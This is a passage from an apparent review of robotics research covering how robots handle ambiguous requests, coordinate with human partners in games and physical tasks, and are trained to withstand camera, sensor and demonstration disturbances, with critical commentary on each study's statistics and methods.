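A robot can also collect evidence while it searches for an object. AIUTA, by Taioli and colleagues, is for a robot looking for one particular object in a home. When the robot sees a candidate, it first asks its own vision-language model about the object and discards doubtful answers. It then decides whether to ask the person, accept the object or keep looking. Ask-to-Act uses reinforcement learning instead. A language model generates the rewards during training, so the policy can learn when a question is worthwhile without demonstrations of good questions. The rewards fix how many extra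 questions are acceptable to avoid one mistake, so a household with different priorities would need different rewards.

*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) uses what a robot remembers about its user to respond to vague requests. The robot observes which tasks the person does alone and which they hand over, and estimates what each task demands, such as reaching overhead or lifting. A simple statistical model learns which demands lead the person to request help. When a vague request arrives, the system proposes possible tasks, multiplies each one's relevance by the person's estimated preference for help with it, and offers the one or two with the highest scores.

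In three scenarios, a person asked for help with the laundry after earlier requests that involved reaching high, bending down or heavy lifting. At least one of the top two suggestions fitted the earlier requests and helped to start the washer in 9 of 10 trials for reaching and all 10 for both bending and lifting. Without the preference model, neither suggestion fitted the earlier requests in 7 of 10 trials for reaching and 6 of 10 for lifting.

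Aliasghari and Nejat built a clear pattern into each history, and no outside users took part. Generating the suggestions took 56 to 76 seconds on average. Less reasoning cut this to 20 to 24 seconds but made the suggestions somewhat worse. By then, a person who can reach the washer may have started it themselves. The robot also can't rely on memory for a choice that varies from day to day, such as whether someone wants the fresh tea or the empty cup, so the researchers still have the user confirm the suggestion.

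### How people handle the same problem

These methods treat an unresolved ambiguity as a reason to ask. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) found that people seldom ask when an instruction is ambiguous. The study used 100 conversations from a building game in which an "architect", who can see the target structure, instructs a "builder", who places the blocks.

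The conversations contained 40 annotated cases in which a word such as "that" could refer to more than one thing. Only one of these cases was close to the subject of a later clarification question. Many were harmless. For example, when an architect says "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know exactly what "that" refers to.

Builders asked 182 questions to clarify something, mostly details the architect had left out, such as "what color blocks?" In the terms used here, they asked about underspecified instructions and rarely about ambiguous ones. They also asked 218 questions to confirm something, often after acting; a typical one was "like that?"

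Builders who acted before asking sometimes made mistakes. One architect told the builder to place blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder guessed, the architect objected, and the builder corrected the work and then asked for confirmation. At the same point in the conversation, a language model asked which of two blocks the architect meant. In another case, a builder had to redo a lot of work after misunderstanding "the same thing on the other side".

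For the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the scene, the builders asked no relevant questions at the time, while Llama 3.3 asked five and DeepSeek-R1 asked three. The prompt told the models to include a question if anything was unclear, so they might have asked fewer without that instruction. Madge and colleagues did not measure whether the models' questions would have saved any work.

### When to act first and correct later

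A misplaced block in the game does almost no harm, because the architect sees the mistake at once and the builder can remove the block. Weighing the probability of a mistake against the harm it does therefore favours guessing over asking. Suppose two cups are equally likely to be the one the speaker means, and a question takes five seconds. If the cups are in another room and a wrong trip wastes 40 seconds, guessing loses 20 seconds on average, so the robot should ask. If both are on the table and the speaker can redirect the arm in two seconds, guessing loses one second on average, so the robot should start reaching.

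The second calculation works only if the person is watching and willing to object. Someone who has turned away will not notice the mistake until the wrong cup arrives, and a polite person may accept it, which the robot could take as confirmation. Some actions also can't be corrected, so it is too late to ask "like that?" once the robot has poured out the tea or switched on a microwave with a metal bowl inside.

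A robot can often split an action into a part it can undo and a part it can't. It could lift the nearer cup, pause where the speaker can see it, and empty the cup only if the speaker nods. Current tests do little to encourage this. *AmbiK*, for example, is a text-only test that scores the options a planner keeps and whether it asks, so on the honey task it can't credit a robot for holding up the plastic container and waiting for a reaction.

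## Experiments with human partners

Researchers need a human partner, or a stand-in for one, to test whether a robot can wait for a nod or keep clear of a reaching arm. Much of this work uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use it to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

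### Private conventions

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the game. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both get the same points. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with other agents in training. Another learned by playing with a model of a human player. To build that model, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They set aside some of the recordings to build a second model, which served as the test partner.

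The agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies. With the test partner, they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people, and the agent trained with a human model did much better. The pattern was weaker with real participants, but the agent trained with the human model still scored higher in most kitchens, and significantly higher in some.

Self-play had already produced agents that beat experts at Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues describe a kitchen where the person should add an onion to one pot while the agent fetches a dish for the soup in another. If the person goes for a dish instead, an agent that expects perfect play assumes the person will turn round, so it keeps heading for a dish too. A Boltzmann model of the person would allow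 for such mistakes.

Copies that learn together can also settle on private conventions, habits that work only if both partners share them. Agents trained on the card game Hanabi, for example, learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Two copies of a kitchen robot might learn that whichever is nearer the sink gives way. This rule would keep them from colliding with each other, but one of them could run into a person at the sink who didn't know to give way.

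Carroll and colleagues' model of human behaviour predicted real participants much less accurately than it predicted the test partner, but the agent trained with it was still the better teammate. Relying on a model's exact predictions was riskier, because a planner that did so sometimes got stuck when its partner behaved differently.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Later researchers trained agents with a range of partners so that the agents would not depend on one partner's habits. This did not always prepare them for what people want. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person was collecting only tomatoes for a soup, but one such agent added onions, which made the soup worthless. The agent's training partners differed in skill but all played for points, so probably none avoided onions.

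*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people and found that players followed several conventions in the same kitchen. Only one agent scored above 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner.

Zhang and colleagues tested six agents with 73 people recruited online. Each person played one short game with each agent. The researchers' own agent, CECP, had trained with many partners in many kitchens, but never in the two kitchens used in the test. It still scored higher than the other five, four of which had trained in those kitchens. Participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

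Self-trained agents still develop private conventions, however. In a simpler game, both players must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. An agent trained with copies of itself in many layouts coped well with new goal positions, but its score fell when it met a new partner. When both the goals and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as CECP. Zhang and colleagues also compared what several self-trained agents did in Overcooked when holding an onion just below a pot. Some tended to move left and others to move up or use the pot, and either habit could work with a partner who expected it.

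Scores with people still tend to be lower than scores with other agents. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found this with 40 participants and attributed it to the participants' varied experience of the game. Short games may not show how well a pair adapts. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used games of 2,400 steps, or four minutes, partly to give each pair time to adjust. Zhang and colleagues' games with people lasted only 200 steps. Their results therefore describe a first meeting, and are more relevant to a robot among strangers than to one that works with the same family every day.

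Overcooked also leaves out most of what makes a real kitchen difficult. The agent always knows where everything is, it moves one square at a time, and bumping into its partner only causes a delay.

### Scripted people in a simulator

*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places simulated people next to a simulated robot arm in 13 tasks. The person is an instructor who points or demonstrates, a collaborator who shares the work, or an intruder who interferes with it. A language model wrote the scripts, and another model generated the body movements. Of 2,000 generated sequences, 786 passed automatic and manual checks.

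Besides success, the benchmark measures how well the robot's timing matches the person's, how quickly it responds, whether it follows the required order of steps, and how safely it behaves. The safety score combines measures such as freedom from collisions and recovery after a disruption. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 50 sequences per task and tested them on ten others. GR00T N1.5 is an earlier version of the GR00T model used in the LIBERO tests.

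| Person's role | Model | Success (%) | Timing match | Response delay | Order followed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | GR00T N1.5 | 53.3 | 0.463 | 0.001 | 0.667 | 0.993 |
| Instructor | π0.5 | 53.3 | 0.421 | 0.028 | 0.667 | 0.990 |
| Instructor | ACT | 43.3 | 0.341 | 0.165 | 0.667 | 0.984 |
| Collaborator | GR00T N1.5 | 50.0 | 0.394 | 0.207 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Collaborator | π0.5 | 45.7 | 0.355 | 0.146 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
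| Collaborator | ACT | 37.1 | 0.286 | 0.078 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Intruder | GR00T N1.5 | 10.0 | 0.276 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| Intruder | π0.5 | 10.0 | 0.254 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.729 |
| Intruder | ACT | 10.0 | 0.224 | 0.016 | 1.000 | 0.721 |

With instructors, the robots often followed the wrong cue or started before the instructor had finished. With collaborators, they often chose the right action but did it too early or too late. When an intruder disrupted their original plan, they often carried on with it.

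The order score is the same for all three models in each role, so it does not help to compare them. A high order score also does not mean that a robot succeeded. All the models followed the required order perfectly in the intruder tasks and still failed nine times out of ten. A robot could get full marks for order by reaching for a cup and closing its gripper, even if someone had taken the cup away in between. A short response delay does not guarantee success either, since a robot can respond quickly but wrongly by acting before the person has finished pointing.

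The success rates are imprecise. The intruder results are consistent with three successes in 30 trials for each model, which gives a Wilson interval of about 3% to 26%. Even the upper end is clearly below the rate of about 50% that the two VLAs reached in the other roles.

Liu and colleagues also tested GR00T N1.5 on a small physical arm, with one task for each role. After training on 20 real demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. When it was first trained on simulated versions of the tasks, it succeeded in 13 of 30. This improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.007), but it may not be due to the simulated people, because the second version also had more training with the arm and the objects. Training on the same simulated tasks without people would have helped separate the two explanations.

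### People beside a physical robot

In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 164 hours of demonstrations in which one person remotely controlled a two-armed robot while another worked with it or beside it. For six of the 60 tasks, the researchers trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 on about 200 demonstrations each and tested them in 20 trials. A trial succeeded only if the robot completed every step, followed the person's timing or cues where the task required it, and never touched the person or anything the person was holding.

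| Task | What the person does | Success of π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Table serving | Lays a napkin under dishes that the robot lifts | 95 |
| Shelf cleaning | Lifts objects so that the robot can dust | 45 |
| Waste sorting | Sorts bottles while the robot sorts cans | 65 |
| Box packaging | Packs a second box at the same table | 85 |
| Donut serving | Points to a donut | 95 |
| Food storage | Points to a container | 70 |

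GR00T N1.6 did worse than the other model on every task. Song and colleagues also trained both models on demonstrations with nobody else present. The versions trained with people outperformed these most in waste sorting and box packaging, where the person and the robot reach into the same space.

In those two tasks, π0.5 retreated from the person's arm in all 92 recorded conflicts, and GR00T N1.6 retreated in about 93% of its 110. With only 92 conflicts, π0.5's true rate could be as low as 96%. At that rate, with two or three conflicts per trial, a collision would occur in about one trial in ten.

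The details of the demonstrations mattered as much as the person's presence. In an early version of waste sorting, the operators stopped the robot when someone reached in, and the trained robot often collided with the person. When the operators pulled the arms back instead, the robot learned to do the same. A robot trained on demonstrations in which the person always pointed immediately began to move before the gesture. After the researchers varied the delay up to 30 seconds, the robot would wait up to four minutes for someone to point.

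This waiting caused a different problem when nobody was there. In food storage, the robot waited for a gesture even though the written instruction already said which container to use. A robot could also pass the pointing tests by reading "the third container from the left" in the instruction, so passing does not prove that it could understand "that one" from a pointing finger.

### Different clothes, bodies and numbers of people

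Song and colleagues then changed the person without retraining the robot. Across the six tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 75.8% of trials with the usual person in their usual clothes. Success fell to 65.0% when the person wore colours absent from training, and to 64.2% with people of a different build.

Each figure comes from 120 trials, and Fisher's exact test gives p-values of roughly 0.09 and 0.07 for the two declines. Both declines are probably real, but neither is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Most of the extra failures were slips and missed grasps, while the robot yielded and timed its movements about as well as before. A purple shirt could make the robot drop a can because the network receives the whole image and may have learned to associate parts of it with particular movements.

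The robot misread more pointing gestures when the person's build changed. This test used only three people, who ranged from 162 cm and 57 kg to 170 cm and 120 kg. They presumably also differed in how they moved and pointed, so their body outlines may not explain all of the increase in errors.

These policies apparently made little use of people's faces, although the cameras captured them. When the researchers retrained π0.5 on videos with blurred faces, the number of successes changed by at most one in 20 trials on each task. Such a robot would probably not slow down in response to a startled expression unless the person also moved.

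In another test, two people stood side by side and took turns sorting waste. The robot succeeded in 65% of 20 trials, the same rate as with one person, and avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the people moved at the same time, which never occurred in the training data. Song and colleagues do not report how many of the 46 conflicts involved simultaneous movement. If only a few did, the robot may collide often in a busy kitchen, where people do not take turns.

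### Scripted, recorded and live people compared

*COOPERA* tested the same assistant with simulated, recorded and live people. A language model played the simulated people, each with a personality and habits. The assistant watched the first task in an activity, such as setting the table, and guessed how to help with the rest. It received feedback each evening. Six volunteers recorded their routines for five days, and six people took part live. The scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both unwanted help and missed chances to help.

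| Setting | Simulated | Recorded | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, same home | 0.505 | 0.498 | 0.488 |
| Same person, different homes | 0.465 | 0.471 | 0.467 |
| Different people, same home | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.431 |
| Different people, different homes | 0.344 | 0.322 | 0.349 |

Live participants were no harder to help than simulated ones, and in the last setting the score was slightly higher with live participants. The researchers think this is probably because people stuck to their usual routines in the short sessions. The set-up also restricted them. They typed their choices from a list of objects and movements, and a simulated body carried out those choices, so nobody could hesitate halfway through a reach or put a cup down in an unusual place.

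The same study found that unfamiliar people were harder to handle than unfamiliar homes. Earlier experience raised the score from 0.269 to 0.465 in an unfamiliar home with a familiar person, but only from 0.258 to 0.343 with an unfamiliar person.

Scripted people make comparisons fair because every robot faces the same movements, and simulated ones can interfere in ways that would be dangerous for a real person. But the intruders in HRIBench follow a fixed schedule whatever the robot does, so they never jump back or lose patience. The people in HABIT were real but also followed a script. In waste sorting, for example, the researchers fixed the order in which the person picked up the bottles. The same trained operator took part in all the standard trials, and someone who had never worked with the robot might hesitate more.

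Recordings contain real detours and changes of mind, but a recorded person cannot react to the robot. Carroll and colleagues used recordings to train a model that could react to its partner, but it was unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Two copies sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that made them take a random step. The benefit of training with human data also appeared larger in tests with the model than in tests with real participants. Such models are useful for discarding poor agents early, but they are a weak guide to how large an improvement people will see.

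Live participants can adapt to the robot, misunderstand it and get annoyed with it. They are also expensive, so experiments tend to be small and short, and a single session can't show what happens once the novelty has worn off.

### Trust and reactions to mistakes

Robots also affect how willing people are to rely on them. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 29 people solve two puzzles with a small talking robot, with no hidden operator to correct its errors. In the first puzzle, people had to identify one of 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In the second, they had to work out a location from technical logs and could choose whether to use the robot's help. A responsive version of the robot offered encouragement and guidance when a person seemed stuck or frustrated, while a neutral version gave brief answers and checked in after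 long silences.

The main analysis excluded five sessions in which speech recognition failed in more than 60% of exchanges. Among the remaining 24 people, the responsive robot scored 67 out of 100 on one trust questionnaire and the neutral robot scored 39. On a second questionnaire, the scores were 77 and 59. Accuracy on the puzzles was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the suspect puzzle, 9 of 14 people succeeded with the responsive robot and 3 of 10 with the neutral one. This difference is suggestive but also not statistically significant.

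The effect on trust is less certain than these scores suggest. When all 29 people were included, the estimated advantage after adjusting for prior attitudes to robots was about seven points on each scale, and the range of plausible values included zero. Heron and Lau acknowledge that leaving out failed sessions may have inflated the effect, because the robot's manner could influence whether a conversation breaks down. Assignment was also only partly random, since people who replaced no-shows took the next free slot.

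The study does not show that a friendly tone creates trust. The responsive robot also gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral one, so people may have trusted it because it helped more. If tone alone raised trust, it could make people less careful about checking which cup the robot brought. The study did not measure whether participants followed bad advice.

Heron and Lau did not introduce errors deliberately, but their study offers some evidence on how people behave when a robot keeps making mistakes. In the five worst sessions, conversations stalled and people skipped stages of the task. In the other sessions, people showed less positive engagement when the robot misheard them more often. The mishearing may have reduced their engagement, but bored participants may also have mumbled and been misheard more often as a result. The responsive robot's advantage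 on the first questionnaire seemed to shrink as misunderstandings increased, but the estimate was very uncertain.

Participants had no way to notice some of the robot's mistakes. The robot sometimes treated "orange hair" as different from "red hair" and gave the wrong answer. A participant who believed that answer could rule out the right suspect and never know why the puzzle had gone wrong. An experiment on how people adapt to a robot's mistakes would need to have the robot make the same visible mistake at the same point with every participant, then record whether people rephrased their request, watched the robot more closely or did the job themselves.

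## Training and design methods that improve robustness

If a kitchen robot misses the cup after someone knocks its camera, it probably trained with the camera in one position. The obvious remedy is to vary the training conditions, which engineers call domain randomisation when a simulator picks the variations at random. Developers can also change the network's training objective, or redesign the system so that some disturbances never reach the network. Any of these changes may reduce performance on ordinary tasks.

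### More varied demonstrations

Fei and colleagues tried the first remedy on the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO suites at once. They replayed LIBERO's recorded demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded. They collected 4,000 runs for each of five changes (background, lighting, camera position, instruction wording and image noise) and 2,400 with distracting objects. After filtering, over 20,000 runs remained, and they trained the model on these for 100,000 steps. The table gives success rates in percent on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark.

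| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | 37.2 |
| Blur, fog | 78.6 | 89.3 | 10.7 |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 8.9 |
| Starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | 8.6 |
| Wording | 81.0 | 85.8 | 4.8 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 2.9 |
| Light | 92.7 | 94.9 | 2.2 |
| All tasks | 67.9 | 79.5 | 11.6 |

The 37.2-point gain is over the same model before retraining, although the paper describes it as a lead over the next best model. The lead over that model, π0-fast, was 27.7 points. Even so, after retraining on data that included moved cameras, the same network could cope with most camera changes, which had been among the most damaging perturbations.

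Replaying a recorded reach still works under different lighting, but the arm misses if the bowl has moved or the arm starts somewhere else. Fei and colleagues therefore added no demonstrations with moved targets or new starting poses, and the starting-pose score stayed low.

A more serious objection is that the same software generated the training and test perturbations. The backgrounds and distracting objects added in training differed from those in the test, but the training cameras were only five degrees away from the test cameras, or about nine centimetres for a camera one metre from the scene. The 92.8% therefore measures performance on views close to those in training. A harder test would leave a whole range of camera angles out of training.

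The experiment also had no comparison model trained for another 100,000 steps on the original demonstrations, so some of the gains may come from longer training. The paper doesn't report the retrained model's success rate on unaltered tasks, so it is unclear whether retraining reduced performance on them.

### Training against the most harmful perturbations

With random variation, much of the training can cover conditions that the model already handles. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for the most harmful perturbations and trains the model on them. Its main experiments use π0, a model that generates actions by flow matching.

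In ordinary flow-matching training, the software takes a demonstrated chunk of actions *A* and some random numbers ε, and mixes them:

*M* = τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε

The mixture is pure noise when τ is 0 and the demonstrated actions when τ is 1. The network receives the mixture and the robot's observations *o* (its images and instruction), and learns to predict the difference *u* = ε − *A*. In use, it starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted difference in small steps until an action remains.

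RobustVLA adds two terms to the usual squared error:

loss = ‖ *v*(*M*, *o*) − *u* ‖² + ‖ *v*(*M*′, *o*) − (*u* − δ) ‖² + ‖ *v*(*M*, *o*′) − *u* ‖²

Here *v* is the network's prediction. For the second term, the software adds a small error δ to the demonstrated actions, which changes the mixture to *M*′. It searches for the δ that raises the loss most, within a limit of 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on the altered actions discourages the network from fitting each demonstration too closely.

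The third term replaces the observations with a perturbed version *o*′ but keeps the same target, since a reach for the cup should not change because the image is noisy. To choose a perturbation at each step, the software gives every type a score:

score = increase in loss + √( ln *n* / times tried )

where *n* is the number of training steps so far. Types that raise the loss a lot come up often, and the second part of the score brings neglected types back for another try. The software then adds a small worst-case change to the observation.

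Keeping the target fixed makes sense only if the perturbation doesn't change the right action. If grease makes two cups look identical, the third term still trains the network to reach for the demonstrated one, even though asking which cup to take would be better.

Guo and colleagues tested 17 perturbations on LIBERO. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, for each kind of perturbation. "Random perturbations" refers to π0 trained with randomly chosen changes to its inputs.

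| Version | No change | Actions | Images | Surroundings | Instructions | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 96.0 | 44.5 | 62.6 | 74.8 | 80.9 | 62.6 |
| Random perturbations | 94.8 | 44.3 | 69.9 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| RobustVLA, action term only | 96.0 | 52.8 | 62.0 | 74.9 | 80.4 | 64.8 |
| RobustVLA, input term only | 94.9 | 48.5 | 87.0 | 74.0 | 77.4 | 71.7 |
| RobustVLA, both terms | 95.5 | 53.3 | 90.0 | 76.9 | 88.5 | 76.6 |

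The full method gained 14 points on average and lost half a point on unperturbed tasks. Doubling the limit on δ cut the unperturbed score to 93.9% without improving the average under action perturbations. The searches make training slower, but the finished model runs about as fast as π0.

Random perturbations did not help overall. This seems to contradict the LIBERO-Plus experiment, where Fei and colleagues also varied conditions without searching for the worst ones and their model improved on every kind of change. Guo and colleagues suggest that their randomly perturbed version fitted a few easy perturbations. It helped with some damaged images, raising success with dead pixels from 20.8% to 54.5%, but success with distracting text in the instruction fell from 79.2% to 56.7%. Random variation can evidently work, but the result depends on the mixture of perturbations and how the model trains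 on them.

The gains were smaller for perturbed actions than for perturbed images. One likely reason is that the second term alters the demonstrated action but not the images that follow it, so the network never trains on the situation a wrong movement leads to. DAgger does collect data from those situations. Among the action perturbations, the largest gain was for a constant bias of 0.03, equal to the limit used in training. Success under that bias rose from 23.0% to 42.3%, while success under the other four rose by five to eight percentage points.

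The team also trained a physical arm on 25 demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as placing bread on a plate. They added a neon light and stray objects, disturbed the motor calibration and the commands sent to the arm, and passed spoken instructions, some in dialect, through a speech recogniser. They altered the camera images in software, as in the simulation. Every method succeeded in every trial without these perturbations, but with them RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's.

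On one task, picking up a blue bowl, π0 improved from 37.5% to 65.0% when the number of demonstrations rose from 25 to 100, while RobustVLA improved from 92.5% to 95.0%. Four times as much ordinary data therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the two models.

### Disturbing the demonstrator

Recordings of smooth, successful work contain few examples of recovery. *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds some by having a second person interfere while an operator controls the robot remotely. When the gripper comes within 15 centimetres of a piece of fruit, the second person may move or turn the fruit. They may also move the plate, or change the instruction once the robot is holding the fruit. The recordings include the operator's adjustments to this interference, as well as the operator's own fumbles and second attempts. Robots trained on these data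 tried again after closing the gripper on nothing.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on either 120 ordinary demonstrations or 80 disturbed ones and ran each task ten times. The two sets had a similar number of video frames. When someone moved the fruit or the plate during a trial, the robot trained on ordinary demonstrations always failed, while the one trained on disturbed demonstrations succeeded 88% of the time. Over a wider set of tests, with and without disturbances, average success was 24% with all the ordinary data, 65% with a fifth of the disturbed data and 89% with all of it.

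However, apart from the second person's interference, the two sets of demonstrations also differed in where the fruit was placed. It lay near the centre of a table at one height in the ordinary set, but could be anywhere in the work area, at varying heights, in the disturbed set. The robot trained on the ordinary set failed every trial in which the fruit started away from the centre, even when nobody touched it. Training on a third set, with varied starting positions and heights but no interference, would show how much of the gain came from disturbing the operator.

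Training on disturbed data did not reduce success on the easiest task, where the robot always succeeded with fruit near the centre at the normal height. However, the 80 disturbed demonstrations took about 127 minutes of work, counting both operators and labelling, compared with 70 minutes for the 120 ordinary ones. The paper reports slightly less time per frame for disturbed demonstrations, 45.8 milliseconds against 46.7, but this counts only one operator. If a fifth of the disturbed set were enough, it would take about 25 minutes, so the method could still save labour.

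This method may suit large networks better than small ones. ACT, the small network used in several earlier tests, became more robust in an informal trial, but its grasping was hesitant when the object's height varied. Huang and colleagues attribute this hesitation partly to the network's limited capacity.

### Teachers with perfect information

Developers of legged robots have also used information that exists only in a simulator. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) first trained a "teacher" policy by trial and error with exact data on the terrain and the forces on the feet. They then trained a "student" policy to produce the same movements from the sensor data a physical robot would have. During the student's training, the simulator sometimes shifted its terrain map and sometimes added so much noise that the map was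 useless.

The student has a memory, which lets it compare the map with readings from the robot's legs. If the map shows solid ground but a foot sinks into snow, the student can give the map less weight. The physical robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

Later work applied the method to harder movements and simpler sensors. In *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots* (2023), for example, the student used a single depth camera to jump gaps and climb obstacles. Driving researchers use a similar arrangement. The planners that Tao and colleagues compared learned from a simulated driver that could read the simulator's true state.

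Memory helps a walking robot correct errors in its terrain map because its feet soon touch the ground. Memory would not help a kitchen robot copy a teacher's choice between two cups if the robot's camera lens had been greasy from the start, because it would have no clear earlier images to draw on.

### Weighting sensors by local reliability

Tao and colleagues trained their planner to estimate which parts of its camera and lidar data are damaged. During training, software adds one of 13 simulated faults and records the damage *m* at each point, from 0 for untouched to 1 for destroyed. The network processes a clean copy and a damaged copy of the same data and learns to predict a variance *V*, its measure of uncertainty, for each point. The training target for the damaged copy is

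log *V*(damaged) = log *V*(clean) + α*m*

For most of the network's outputs, α is 3, so a destroyed point should have about 20 times the variance of a clean one. The planner then multiplies the data from each region by a weight that falls as the variance rises. A second weight sets how much the planner relies on the camera and how much on the lidar, with at least 15% for each. If mud covers part of the lens, the planner can discount that part and still use the rest of the image.

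The planner outscored TransFuser in the closed-loop tests described earlier. To find out which weights mattered, the researchers damaged the data by increasing amounts and switched the weights on and off. With the weights off and about half the data from both sensors damaged, the typical error in the planned path reached 1.3 metres. The weight between sensors cut this to 0.4 metres, and adding the weights for individual regions cut it to 0.3. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the network was trained with the weights and then tested without them. A network trained without them would be a fairer comparison.

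Dividing weight between two sensors works less well when both are bad. As damage to both increased, the weight on the lidar fell sharply and the weight on the camera rose, even though the camera data were also getting worse. This happened because the lidar's variance responded more strongly to damage, and lowering the weight on one sensor raises the weight on the other.

The planner also has to detect when sensor data is degraded. A mild shift in the camera's colours raised the variance by only 10%, while the worst lidar fault raised it almost 58-fold. None of the 13 faults was a misaligned sensor, so the planner might well rely on data from a lidar that has been knocked out of alignment, because that data would still look clean.

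### Separating the words from the movement

The methods described so far change what a network learns from disturbed inputs, but a designer can also remove a disturbance before it reaches the network, as the language filter by Moskalenko and colleagues did with stray remarks. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) builds this approach into a VLA called w²VLA, short for "where" and "what". A language-model planner rewrites the instruction as short commands, each with a skill and an object, such as "pick up by the handle" and "white mug". A separate vision-language network, which does not change during training, marks the object's position in the image. The action network receives the position first and then the skill.

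The separation is meant to stop the network from tying a movement to the object it was demonstrated with. In one physical test, the training data showed the arm rotating a carrot and moving a banana back five centimetres. The researchers then asked the arm to rotate the banana. They scored each attempt for choosing the right object, making the right movement and finishing the task. Over four such tests, w²VLA scored 95.1% on the demonstrated pairs and 91.7% on the swapped ones, while π0.5 scored 95.8% on the demonstrated pairs and 38.2% on the swapped ones. On the swapped pairs, π0.5 usually went to the right object but made the movement it had learned for that object.

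w²VLA's training also hid part of the visual input half the time, so that the network could not infer the movement from the object's appearance. Without this step, the model's score on swapped pairs in one test fell from 94.4% to 58.3%.

The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus, in percent.

| Condition | w²VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.6 | 96.9 |
| Wording | 88.6 | 86.5 |
| Blur, fog | 88.1 | 86.7 |
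| Background | 87.5 | 95.2 |
| Light | 87.0 | 96.1 |
| Layout | 67.3 | 86.0 |
| Starting pose | 59.9 | 76.6 |
| Camera | 9.8 | 72.0 |
| All changes | 69.7 | 84.6 |

The design explains why new wording did not change the score. If the planner turns every version of an instruction into the same command, the action network receives the same words. If the planner misread an instruction, it would send the network a clear but wrong command.

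The evidence for resistance to blur and fog is less convincing. The network that marks objects could not recognise objects in LIBERO's crude graphics, and in one check it failed to pick out the target in any of 3,775 steps. Tsagkas and colleagues therefore took each object's position from the simulator's records. Blur in the image could not affect these positions, so a physical robot with a greasy lens would have less protection than the 88.1% suggests.

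As in the other LIBERO tests, moving the camera changes which movement corresponds to a given image position, even if the marked position is accurate. Tsagkas and colleagues propose converting the position to three-dimensional coordinates measured from the robot's base. That would need a depth measurement and an up-to-date record of the camera's position. If the camera were knocked, the record would be wrong until someone recalibrated it.

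On unaltered tasks, w²VLA's success rate was 8.3 percentage points lower than π0.5's. The design may not account for the whole gap, since w²VLA had only 56 million trained parameters and no earlier training on robot data, while π0.5 has 3.3 billion parameters and had already been trained on a great deal of robot data.

### Learning goals from words and demonstrations together

Robustness to rewording does not help if the instruction itself is vague. A demonstration can supply what the words leave out, but it can also be ambiguous, as in the coffee-carrying experiment by Bobu and colleagues.

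*Masked IRL*, by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), combines demonstrations with language instructions. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function (a score for each possible outcome) from examples of behaviour. A language model reads the instruction and lists which features of the scene matter. Training then penalises the reward function if its output changes when only the other features change. If the instruction is vague, the language model first uses the demonstration to clarify it. For example, someone might say "keep it away from there" while guiding a cup in a wide curve around a laptop. The curve shows that "there" means the laptop, and the words indicate that distance matters, rather than the cup's height or speed.

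Hwang and colleagues report results up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn rewards from language and demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data. But if the language model leaves a feature that the person cares about off the list, training prevents the reward function from using it.

### Training with many partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed Fictitious Co-Play as a remedy for private conventions. They trained several agents separately, each with copies of itself and from a different random start, so that the agents developed different habits. They saved each agent at the beginning, middle and end of its training, so the collection included both unskilled and skilled partners. A final agent then learned to cooperate with the whole collection. When paired with people in Overcooked, it scored higher than agents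 trained with copies of themselves or with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

All those partners were trained to score points, so *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* added partners trained to pursue other rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained their CECP agent in varied kitchens as well as with varied partners. Each extension requires more training, and none guarantees that the training partners include one who behaves like the robot's eventual user.

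### Gains on disturbances absent from training

Most of the large gains above came in tests that resembled the training. The gains were usually much smaller when researchers tested a different kind of disturbance.

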